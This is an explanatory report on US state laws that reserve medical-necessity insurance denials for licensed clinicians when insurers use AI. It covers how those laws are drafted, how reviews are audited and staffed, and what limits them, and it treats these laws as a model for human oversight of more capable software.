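# Health care laws that require a licensed human decision-maker, as a model for overseeing more capable AI

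## What the health care mandates are and where they came from

Many US states now require a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses, on medical grounds, to pay for a patient's care. Software may sort the requests, summarize the records and recommend an answer, but the refusal takes effect only after a qualified person has made or approved it. This is a human-in-the-loop mandate, meaning that a person must decide each case before any action is taken. A human on the loop instead monitors a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, like a doctor who reviews last week's automatic denials and can reverse them.

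Legislators wrote most of these laws between 2024 and 2026 in response to insurers' growing use of AI. The principle behind them is decades older and comes from a routine, much disliked part of insurance administration.

### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Suppose a doctor wants to order a scan for a patient with back pain, and the patient's plan pays for such scans only if the insurer agrees first. This check is called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends a request with the diagnosis and relevant records. The insurer compares the request with its clinical criteria, then approves it, asks for more information, offers something less, or denies it. Insurers also review care while the patient is receiving it, such as during a hospital stay, and afterwards, when the bill arrives. Utilization review is the general term for reviews of medical necessity at any of these stages, according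 to the health research organization KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

Care is medically necessary, roughly, if a particular patient needs it by accepted clinical standards. Whether the plan covers the service at all is a separate question, which a clerk can usually look up. A decision to deny, delay or reduce coverage because the care is not medically necessary is called an adverse determination, and the state laws on AI deal almost entirely with these decisions.

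Under California's rules, which appear in full in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), a plan has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. It must tell the doctor within 24 hours of deciding. If it denies the request, it must send the patient a written denial within two business days, with the reasons and the criteria it used. It must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial.

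A patient who disagrees with a denial can appeal to the insurer and then, under the Affordable Care Act, ask for an external review by a body independent of the plan. *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health* (West Hawaii Today, 2025) reports that Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the California bill, cited KFF figures that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2 percent of them. These figures cover denied claims of every kind, not only those denied for lack of medical necessity. Even so, the first decision is final for nearly everyone, which helps explain why legislators care so much about who makes it.

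### A rule from the managed-care era

California has licensed and regulated health plans since the Knox-Keene Health Care Service Plan Act of 1975. One provision of the code that governs those plans reads: "No individual, other than a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The restriction applies only to denials and modifications, so other plan staff may approve a request.

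The procedures around that provision date from the years when health maintenance organizations (plans that hold down costs by controlling which care their members receive) dominated the market. FindLaw's *Health Industry Alert* (1999) lists SB 59 among that year's California reforms. The bill set procedures and time limits for a plan's review of a physician's treatment request. The law professor Monahan (2026) recalls in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that the public in that period was angry at the "faceless bureaucrats" who overruled the treating doctor. People worried that someone unqualified, with a budget to protect, was making decisions about care.

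Read literally, a rule that no *individual* without a licence may deny care leaves open whether a program may deny it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) listed the old restriction on unlicensed individuals in its summary of existing law for legislators, but nothing specific to AI, a gap that Becker's bill filled.

### California's law and its spread

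Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. The act bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The tool must use the patient's own clinical information, not only group data. Regulators must be able to inspect the tool, and the health plan must periodically review its performance.

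*Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives his stated reason for the bill, which was that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand" a patient's history and needs and can therefore produce erroneous or biased decisions. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians whose requests insurers can turn down, sponsored the bill. Three insurers' associations opposed it unless legislators removed the clause that gave a clinician final approval. Their opposition failed. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0.

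The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave legislators an example of what might go wrong. A hospital trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new patients were at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended sending people with asthma home. In the data, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients, but only because hospitals already treated them as emergencies. A doctor would see this mistake at once, even though it would not show up in the model's average accuracy.

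California had a federal precedent. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits to older Americans, have had to base medical necessity decisions on the individual's circumstances and to have a suitable professional review any denial. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describes this rule as the template for the states.

Illinois also acted in 2024. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Some lists add Connecticut, but Public Citizen's tracker, *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions*, marks all four of the Connecticut bills it follows as failed. Connecticut did announce AI rules for its own employees' health plans in September 2026 (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee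 health plans*). In 2026 Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws on AI in coverage decisions, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* adds Minnesota.

Combining these lists and excluding Connecticut gives thirteen states by August 2026. The number depends on which laws are counted. Indiana's 2026 law, for instance, covers only downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. The thirteen statutes also differ in strength, since some forbid only denials based on AI alone. Three, in Colorado, Georgia and Utah, do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

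Most bills on the subject still fail. Public Citizen's tracker had 57 entries in October 2025, of which five had become law. Manatt Health counted 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in 2026 and six enactments by midsummer. States led by both parties have passed such laws, including Alabama and Texas as well as California and Washington, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also proposed limits.

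Legislators everywhere have given similar reasons for these laws. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, told KFF Health News that people already cannot understand their insurers' answers, and that adding software that cannot explain its decisions would not help. Press investigations into insurers that denied claims in bulk, with little sign that a doctor had reviewed them, added to the pressure. Doctors added to it too. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 61 percent of doctors in a 2024 American Medical Association survey were concerned that health plans' use of AI was increasing denials, though this figure does not show whether denials actually increased.

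Legislators also cite a class action against UnitedHealthcare in which plaintiffs allege that the company used a model with a 90 percent error rate to cut off care for elderly patients. Monahan describes such figures as the share of appealed denials that are overturned. If only a small fraction of patients appeal, those denials are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

Insurers object mainly to the burden of complying with many different laws. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the larger trade group, wants a single national approach.

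### What insurers report doing with AI

The most widely quoted figure on insurers' use of AI comes from a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the states' chief insurance regulators set common standards. Of the 93 health insurers that answered, 84 percent reported using AI or machine learning (NAIC, 2025). The association conducted the survey between November 2024 and January 2025 under the legal authority of 16 states.

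This figure covers health insurers' use of AI for any purpose, including fraud detection and marketing, not just for deciding who gets care. The definition of AI was broad enough to include generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that long predates the current technology. Only companies with more than $250 million in annual premiums or a significant share of a local market had to answer, so the result describes large insurers. It is also almost two years old, which is a long time in this field.

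Among companies that sell individual health plans, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests and 12 percent to deny them, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Those percentages represent 52 and nine of the 76 companies in that market, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025).

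So insurers were using AI mostly for approvals, which the law has never required a licensed person to make. Their public statements are consistent with this. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials involving clinical issues, and Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a congressional committee that AI is "never used for a denial." But a tool that approves some requests automatically also picks out the ones it will not approve, which gives the human reviewer a hint that those might warrant denial.

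### Where the state laws stop

The largest gap in the state laws comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal statute on employee benefits. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law, and KFF expects it to override state rules on AI in claims review too. Most workers with coverage through an employer are in a self-funded plan. State law may therefore require an insurer to use a clinician for one request but not for an identical request from someone in a self-funded plan.

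ERISA has its own standard, a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not yet explained what that means for AI. The department brought a case against a large plan administrator, accusing it of denying claims automatically and in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each one. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the patients.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor whose article Monahan reviews, has proposed a way around the gap. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, but courts have never applied it to general product-safety law. A state could therefore regulate the coverage software as a product, put the duties on the vendor, and require proof that the software works before any plan uses it. The same algorithm would have to meet the same standard regardless of which plan bought it. Oliva concedes that courts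 might not accept the argument for self-funded plans. Her proposal also differs from the mandates because it would test the software in advance and would not depend on a person checking each case.

The other threat to the state laws is federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones by March 11, 2026. Manatt Health reports that the Commerce Department had not published a list as of late July. The task force had acted only once, joining a lawsuit against Colorado's general law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced with a much narrower one.

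An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* makes this point, and so does Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School, who told KFF Health News that the power to preempt generally belongs to Congress. The National Health Law Program is concerned that states will weaken their laws anyway because they fear being sued.

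Congress could preempt state mandates, which the order cannot do. In its 2026 legislative framework, the administration asks Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but let states enforce general laws that protect consumers. It is unclear which category a coverage mandate would fall into. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. The mandates would survive under that wording because a rule about who may deny a claim is a rule about use.

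### A rule written for weaker software

Becker argued for the California law partly on the grounds that algorithms in 2024 could not fully account for a patient's history, so someone who knew that history should decide. This argument weakens as software improves. A system that can process a patient's entire record in seconds may already account for more of the history than a reviewer with a full queue.

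The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had acknowledged this before the bill passed. The committee opened its analysis by observing that AI models can make decisions with an accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities," and it based the case for oversight on biased training data and on reasoning that nobody can inspect. On those grounds, the reviewer has to recognize the particular cases in which the software is wrong, as a doctor would have with the asthma patients, but does not have to be better than the software on average. Recognizing those cases becomes harder as the errors become rarer and less obvious.

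Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off on the AI's proposed decision without specifying what signing off involves. Over time, he said, people tend to approve whatever the computer suggests. Once the AI makes better decisions than its reviewers, those who work through every case afresh may delay correct decisions and sometimes replace them with wrong ones, while those who have learned to trust the software may add only a signature. A legislature may not be able to write a rule that avoids both failures.

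## Writing the rule: which decisions are reserved, for whom, and what counts as review

### Which decisions to reserve

Anyone drafting a human-in-the-loop mandate must first list the decisions that software may not make alone. Nearly all the coverage laws list refusals but not approvals. The plainest example is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which lets algorithms "process and approve prior authorization requests" but bars insurers from using them to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* likewise permits AI for "expedited approvals."

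Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington bill, argued that only physicians should deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). A month earlier, she had given a practical reason, linking the use of AI to the volume of requests that insurers receive (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in house committee*, 2026).

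The practical reason to reserve only denials is workload. Suppose a plan receives 10,000 requests a month and its software can approve 8,500 of them immediately. Its clinicians then have 1,500 files to read. If the law reserved every decision, they would have to read all 10,000, and patients whose requests nobody doubted would wait in the same queue as everyone else. Wrong denials also need more outside protection, because they fall on patients who will probably not appeal. Insurers already have a reason to look for wrong approvals, which cost them money.

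Wrong approvals can still do harm. A patient may undergo an operation she did not need, and other members pay for it through their premiums. Nobody appeals an approval, so software that approves too freely produces no complaints. California and Washington require insurers to review their tools' performance periodically, but neither law specifies that the review must cover approvals.

California's law is less clear than Washington's about whether software may approve requests. The older part of the code lets ordinary plan staff approve them, but a paragraph the legislature added in 2024 provides that a "determination of medical necessity shall be made only by" a competent licensed professional. Read literally, this covers approvals on medical grounds as well as refusals, so a clinician would have to make both. A cross-reference to the older restriction suggests that legislators meant only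 refusals. A drafter who wants to let software approve requests would do better to say so explicitly, as Washington did.

Insurers can also approve less care than the doctor ordered, such as ten therapy sessions instead of twenty. California's law covers this with the words "deny, delay, or modify." Iowa's 2026 law covers decisions to "downgrade" a request, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Washington lets patients appeal the approval of a less intensive service as they would a denial, but its requirement of a licensed decision-maker mentions only denials. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) covers denied claims and the "direct denial" of a prior authorization, but does not mention reductions or delays. Downcoding, in which the insurer pays a claim under a lower-paying billing code, mostly falls outside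 these laws because the insurer does not dispute that the care was necessary.

Some refusals involve no medical judgment, such as those for a missing form or a lapsed enrollment. The Arizona Legislature's bill *claims; prior authorization; conduct*, as introduced, expressly exempted these from human review. A committee amendment, summarized by the Arizona House of Representatives, removed the exemption and barred AI from denying care for any reason "that involves the use of medical judgment," including that a treatment was experimental. The enacted law contains neither provision and covers only medical necessity. Texas's law includes experimental treatment in its definition of an adverse determination.

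This boundary gives insurers a way to avoid review by a clinician. An insurer could ask for more records, wait, and then deny the request as incomplete. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (SB 319, 2026) partly guards against this. It requires insurers to report separately how many requests they denied because the provider sent incomplete information, so the state could see a sudden rise.

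Illinois took a much broader approach in 2025 by reserving all psychotherapy for licensed professionals. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, no person or company may offer therapy to the public in the state, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence," unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but need the client's written consent if the software works from a recorded or transcribed session. They may also use a treatment plan drafted by AI once they have reviewed and approved it. The software may not hold a therapeutic conversation with a client or detect emotions, even if a therapist reviews its work. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy.

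Illinois could hardly have copied the coverage laws here. In utilization review, a legislature can let software approve requests, since approval gives the patient what the doctor requested, but a therapy session has no equivalent decision to leave to software. Reserving the whole service for licensed humans leaves less room for evasion, but it burdens people who cannot find or afford a therapist, and that burden grows as the software improves. The Illinois act contains no performance standard that would let an AI system qualify. Colorado's 2026 act has a similar aim but is narrower, forbidding insurers to cover psychotherapy conducted by an AI system without banning the service.

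### How much the software may contribute

When a law reserves denials for a clinician, its drafters must also decide what the software may do before the clinician sees the case. The most common rule is that AI may not decide alone. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) provides that an AI-based algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds. Colorado's act forbids a denial based "solely on the output" of an AI system without a qualified professional's review and approval.

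Even a cursory review can keep a software recommendation from being the sole basis of a decision. If a reviewer reads the software's summary of the case, finds it convincing and clicks to approve, the denial formally rests on both the software and a physician, but in practice it rests on the software alone. Nebraska makes this somewhat harder to defend, because another section of its act requires a physician to *make* the determination, which means starting from the patient's file. Colorado requires a professional to *approve* the determination, so the review starts from an answer already reached.

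Texas considered three versions of its rule within a few months. The first draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* used the same "sole basis" formula as Nebraska. In March 2025 a Senate committee reported a much stricter text, the committee substitute for *S.B. No. 815* (2025), which barred an insurer's review agent from using an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The act that the Legislature passed keeps only the verb "make" from that list, forbidding review agents to let such a system "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination."

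On a broad reading, an insurer breaks the law when a physician adopts an AI recommendation, because the system has partly made the decision. On a narrow reading, the system only recommended and the physician decided. The drafting history favors the narrow reading. Legislators considered a text that banned suggestions and recommendations but passed one that did not. They also defined an automated decision system as one that can "make, suggest, or recommend" a decision, but prohibited only making one. However, the narrow reading leaves few cases in which a system could "partly" make a decision. The word might still apply to a system that fixes one element of the decision, such as the number of days in hospital, and leaves the rest to a physician. The act also exempts "administrative support" without defining it, and an insurer could argue that the exemption covers a summary of the patient's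 records.

As software improves, the broad reading of the Texas rule would have a growing drawback, because reviewers would have to decide without what might be the best available opinion on the case. But it would also keep the software's answer from influencing their judgment. The "sole basis" rule sacrifices little at any level of capability, but it allows the human contribution to shrink almost to nothing without any change in the law.

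Other states have chosen wording in between. According to the National Law Review, Georgia's law lets AI take part in decision-making but not "supersede" the judgment of the clinician who participates in the review. In California, the tool must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking." Yet the same part of the California code regulates the information on which the tool "bases its determination," which implies that the tool makes one. California legislators seem to have pictured software that produces a provisional answer, which a clinician is free to reject.

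The strictest proposal, a bill before the Minnesota Legislature, would require the physician to attest in writing that AI "was not used in the utilization review process." Read literally, that wording would rule out using AI even to sort incoming requests.

### Who may sign

The laws also differ in whom they allow to refuse care on medical grounds.

| Rule from | Who may make or approve the denial |
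|---|---|
| California Legislature | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues |
| Washington State Legislature | A physician or other licensed professional working within their scope of practice |
| Colorado General Assembly | A clinician, physician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issues |
| Nebraska Legislature | A physician with suitable training or expertise, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician |
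| Arizona Legislature | The insurer's medical director |
| Utah Legislature | A person who knows the patient's condition, or who consults a specialist who does |
| Minnesota Legislature | A physician licensed in the state, in a specialty that typically treats the condition |

Utah's text does not require a physician for the first denial, but only a physician, or a pharmacist if the dispute is about a drug, may hear the appeal. The Texas act does not name a reviewer. It adds a ban on automated determinations to a chapter of the insurance code that already governs review agents. The stricter committee draft would have required a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty as the doctor who ordered the care, but the final act omits that clause and the draft's wider ban.

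A federal rule from April 2023 governs Medicare Advantage coverage starting in January 2024. It requires the plan's reviewer to have expertise in the medical discipline relevant to the requested service, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023). This is stricter than requiring only a license but less strict than Minnesota's requirement of a matching specialty.

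A matching specialty should matter most in unusual cases, where the software is also most likely to be wrong. Any physician would notice that a pneumonia patient with asthma needs a hospital bed, but far fewer could tell that an uncommon combination of cancer drugs suits a particular tumor. Because specialists are scarce, Nebraska reserves them for appeals. The physician who hears the appeal must be board-certified in the same or a similar specialty as the ordering doctor, or have experience treating the condition. That physician must also have had no part in the first denial and have no financial interest in the outcome. But so few patients appeal that most wrong denials would never reach the specialist.

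A reviewer may also be competent in medicine but not in judging software. A cardiologist may understand heart failure thoroughly but not know that the insurer's tool never receives notes from outside hospitals. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* comes closest to addressing this by requiring a professional "competent to evaluate any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence," where other states require competence in the clinical issues. If the software becomes better than the reviewer at judging medical necessity, the reviewer could no longer evaluate it by working out the right answer independently and comparing, and competence would have to mean knowing which kinds of case the tool gets wrong.

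Arizona's choice of the medical director changed less than it seems to. The Arizona Legislature's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the bill records that existing law already required the medical director to sign written denials and made the director responsible for all direct denials on grounds of medical necessity. The new law added a description of what the director, a physician, has to do before signing.

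### What counts as review

That description is two sentences long and appears twice in the act, once for claims and once for prior authorizations. The medical director must "individually review" a denial before it is made, using "independent medical judgment," and a recommendation "from any other source" cannot be the only ground for the denial. The enacted text never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), which marked the law taking effect in July, presents it as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The text applies equally to a recommendation from a nurse, an outside vendor or a computer, so it needs no definition of AI that might go out of date.

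Utah adopted nearly the same words, with an odd exception. A reviewer who lacks knowledge of the patient's condition may consult a specialist and is then exempt from the duty to exercise independent medical judgment, but still may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Presumably legislators wanted to let a generalist defer to an expert. The exception shows how hard it is to demand independence from someone who knows less than the source of the advice. Reviewers will routinely be in that position if the software outperforms them.

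Neither state defines "independent." It could mean that the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the recommendation, which an insurer could arrange by hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has entered their own. Or it could mean only that the reviewer is free to disagree, a standard that almost any licensed reviewer with the power to reject a recommendation would meet. The choice largely determines how much the rule costs and whether it catches errors. A legislature that wants the first meaning has to specify that reviewers record their opinion before they see the software's.

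California and Washington require the reviewer to consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A regulator can check the use of these materials more easily than the reviewer's state of mind, since computer logs would show whether the reviewer opened the record. Neither law settles whether reading an AI-written summary of the record is enough. A reviewer who reads only the summary may miss whatever the software missed.

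Some states make the reviewer answerable to the treating doctor. In Nebraska, the doctor has three business days after receiving notice of a denial to ask for a discussion with the responsible reviewer. The insurer must then report whether the decision stands, within one business day for urgent care and two for other care. California requires the reviewer's name and direct telephone number for the same purpose. A reviewer who has signed without reading the file will find such a conversation difficult, but the treating doctor also has to find time for it.

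Washington requires denial notices to give the board certifications and specialty of the provider "who had clinical oversight over the determination." A patient can then see, for example, that a dermatologist denied heart surgery. But "clinical oversight" could describe a supervisor who never opened the file. Iowa requires a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, which goes to the requesting provider, not the patient, according to the National Law Review. Neither disclosure shows how carefully the reviewer read the case.

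The acts of Arizona, Colorado, Nebraska, Texas and Utah set no minimum time per case, no limit on a reviewer's caseload and no test of whether the reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation. The same is true of California's rules for health plans, Washington's provisions on prior authorization and independent review, and the Medicare regulation on who must review a denial. The deadlines in these texts all encourage faster decisions. Washington allows three calendar days for a standard electronic request and one for an expedited request. Nebraska will cut its limit for urgent requests from 72 hours to 48 in 2028.

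Nebraska comes closest to a rule about working conditions. It bans paying review agents, or rewarding or penalizing individual reviewers, according to the volume of denials. This removes one reason to agree with a recommendation to deny. But an insurer could still legally pay reviewers a bonus for the number of files they close in a day, and the quickest way to close a file is to accept the recommendation that comes with it. An insurer can therefore satisfy most of these laws with nominal review, meaning review that meets the law's formal requirements but would not catch a wrong AI recommendation.

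### Records, audits and penalties

If a statute does not define good review, much depends on what a regulator can find out afterwards. Texas and Nebraska let their regulators audit an insurer's automated system at any time, and Nebraska's insurance department may hire an outside firm to do it. Nebraska and Utah require insurers to disclose publicly that they use AI. California's regulator may inspect the tool and must examine the plan's compliance during its periodic on-site survey. Georgia's law does not explicitly require telling patients or doctors about AI, and Iowa's does not require AI-specific reporting.

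Colorado has the most detailed rules on records. From January 2027, AI systems that insurers use for utilization review must produce and retain audit logs and "model-governance records" to demonstrate compliance. Insurers must also tell the state how humans oversee the systems, including the reviewer's qualifications and whether a human must approve an adverse determination. The audit logs should show that a clinician approved each denial, but the act does not require them to show which documents the clinician opened, for how long, or how often the clinician disagreed with the software.

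Starting in October 2026, larger insurers in Washington State must report each year what percentage of their denials AI aided and which services had the highest rates of reversal on appeal. This is more than most states will know, but insurers will list the reversals by billing code, not by whether AI contributed. The state could learn, for example, that AI aided 60 percent of an insurer's denials without learning whether those were the denials reversed on appeal. Utah's insurers will report the average and median time from request to decision, which includes the time a file spends waiting and so doesn't show how long anyone spent reading it.

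Penalties vary just as much. California's regulator can fine a health plan for each failure to meet any requirement of the section, and a willful violation is a crime. In Illinois, a breach of the therapy law carries a penalty of up to $10,000. An early version of Arizona's law would have made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. That would have put the physician's license at risk, not only the insurer's money. Legislators removed that provision, and the enacted law has no penalty clause of its own.

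Nebraska has a sanction that requires no investigation. If an insurer misses its deadline, the law treats the care as authorized. An insurer with too few reviewers then loses money on every late case, and the patient gets treatment. But because the sanction applies only to late decisions, an understaffed insurer can avoid it by hiring more physicians or by having its current ones sign faster.

### One rehabilitation stay under three laws

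These differences are easiest to see in a single case. A woman breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. On the tenth day, her insurer's software compares her with thousands of similar patients, predicts that she will be ready to leave on day fourteen and recommends ending coverage then. Her therapist reports that she still cannot get out of bed without help. The law that applies depends on her insurance.

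If she has a state-regulated plan in California, the software may not end or shorten her coverage, and it may not base its recommendation solely on group data. A competent licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, her history and her circumstances. The plan may not discontinue her care until it has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a care plan that suits her needs. This last requirement is older than the AI rules and may protect her more than any of them, because someone who has examined her can hold up the discharge even if the plan's reviewer signs without reading.

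In Texas, a conclusion that further rehabilitation is not medically necessary is an adverse determination, so SB 815 bars an automated system from making it "wholly or partly." If those words are read narrowly, a physician may look at the system's recommendation, agree and sign. If they are read broadly, the insurer would have to keep the day-fourteen prediction from the physician and use software only to assemble the file. Either way, the notice must give the principal reasons, the clinical basis, the source of the screening criteria and how to get an independent review. SB 815 itself does not require anyone to examine the patient again or continue her care in the meantime. Under the act, her protection depends on the physician's diligence, an audit or her own appeal.

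If she has Medicare Advantage, federal guidance already covers her situation almost exactly. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sent plans a memo on how to apply the new rule, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). CMS accepts that software may help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but a plan may not end that care based on "that prediction alone." Coverage may end only if the patient no longer needs that level of care when coverage stops, and the plan must re-assess her condition before it sends the notice.

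The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, also counts ending an approved course of treatment early as a formal determination, so a licensed professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. If the patient uses the fast appeal, the plan has to prove that ending coverage is correct.

The Medicare rule is the strongest of the three on evidence, because the plan needs a new finding about this patient and a signature alone is not enough. California's is the strongest on timing. But if the software is right and she is ready to leave on day fourteen, either rule may keep her in the facility for days she does not need, while she is reassessed or the plan waits for her treating provider to agree. The plan pays for those days, and she faces the ordinary risks of a longer stay.

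In the Medicare case, a more capable system that processed each day's therapy notes and measurements would be assessing the patient's present condition, not just predicting it. Such a system might be able to do the required re-assessment, since the memo does not specify who or what must carry it out. A licensed professional would still have to review the decision to end coverage. The system would also have to apply the coverage criteria that Medicare or the plan has published, even if it had found better ones in the data, because CMS does not allow plans to use AI to shift those criteria over time.

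## Staffing the review and predicting where it becomes a bottleneck

### How many reviewers a mandate needs

A law that reserves denials for clinicians commits insurers to a certain amount of clinical labor. Four numbers are enough to estimate it:

Reviewers needed = (requests per year × share sent to a human × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × hours one reviewer spends on cases per year)

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 requests a year and its software sends 10 percent of them to a human. Each case takes 10 minutes, and a reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases. The insurer needs about 11 reviewers to cover the resulting workload of about 16,667 hours a year. If the law required a human to review every request, the insurer would need about 111.

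As the share of requests sent to a human falls, the minutes each review takes tend to rise, because software clears the easy requests first. If a better system halves the share but the remaining cases take 20 minutes each, the insurer still needs 11 reviewers.

Review time per case is also the easiest number for an insurer to cut, because most of the state laws set no minimum. At ten seconds each, one reviewer could sign all 100,000 denials in about ten weeks.

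### Why delay grows sharply near full capacity

Eleven reviewers would fall slightly behind, because the workload requires 11.1. Even staffing that exactly matched the average workload would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer who is idle on a quiet morning cannot use that time to handle requests that arrive in the afternoon.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, with random arrivals and review times. The average time from a request's arrival to its decision is the average review time divided by (1 minus load), where load is the fraction of the reviewer's working time spent on cases. If reviews average 10 minutes, the average time to a decision is 50 minutes at 80 percent load and 200 minutes at 95 percent load. The busier reviewer decides 19 percent more cases, but patients wait four times as long on average.

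Even 200 minutes is short compared with a deadline of several days, so ordinary congestion rarely explains a missed deadline, but sustained overload can. Suppose the insurer hires 12 reviewers, who can handle 108,000 cases a year, and the number sent to them rises from 100,000 to 120,000. The backlog then grows by 1,000 cases a month. After one month, a new case waits more than three calendar days, and after a little over two months it waits a week. The 20 percent rise in volume therefore causes the insurer to miss its legal deadlines, even though every reviewer works as fast as before.

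### The volumes and deadlines insurers face

The largest public count of prior authorization comes from Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) puts the year's total at 52.8 million, of which insurers denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part. Reviewing those denials would take about 460 full-time reviewers nationwide at 10 minutes each, or about 1,370 at 30 minutes each. Reviewing every request for 10 minutes would take nearly 5,900. The figures for denials are minimums, because clinicians also read some requests they approve. Still, even a couple of thousand reviewers is not many for a program with 33 million members, which weakens the argument that insurers cannot afford careful review of denials.

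Which decisions a law reserves for licensed reviewers also affects how the work is divided among insurers. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8 percent of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 percent. Both therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members, so a rule covering only denials would require about the same number of reviews per member at each. A rule covering every request would require three times as many per member at Elevance as at UnitedHealth.

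Since January 2026, federal rules have given Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care plans seven calendar days to decide a standard prior authorization request, half the previous limit, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. Plans on the federal insurance marketplace still have 15 days for standard requests. The rule that shortened the deadlines does not cover drugs, traditional Medicare or commercial insurers, according to the American Society of Hematology. CMS (2026) has since proposed prior authorization rules for drugs.

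Most decisions come well within these limits. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found a median response time of about one day for standard requests in 2025. But the median is a poor measure of how long human review takes. If software approves most requests within minutes, the median request never reaches a clinician, and patients whose requests are denied could wait much longer without changing the median. Insurers do not have to publish the range of their response times or the share that missed the deadline.

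### When the other side uses AI too

Clinicians have also begun to use AI to summarize visits and draft the supporting text for requests, and patients can use it to write appeal letters from their medical records and plan documents, as KFF describes. A letter that once took an evening now takes minutes. The insurer can use software to read the letter, but under a mandate any denial must still come from a clinician, so denial is the one step in the exchange where automation doesn't save labor.

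Appeals have the most room to grow. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, or roughly 470,000 cases. If AI doubled that rate and each additional appeal took 20 minutes, insurers would need about 105 more reviewers. That would add nearly a quarter to the staff needed to review the initial denials at 10 minutes each. Licensed reviewers take time to recruit and train, and the extra cases would wait in the meantime. The insurer with 12 reviewers in the earlier example can handle only 8 percent more cases before its backlog starts to grow.

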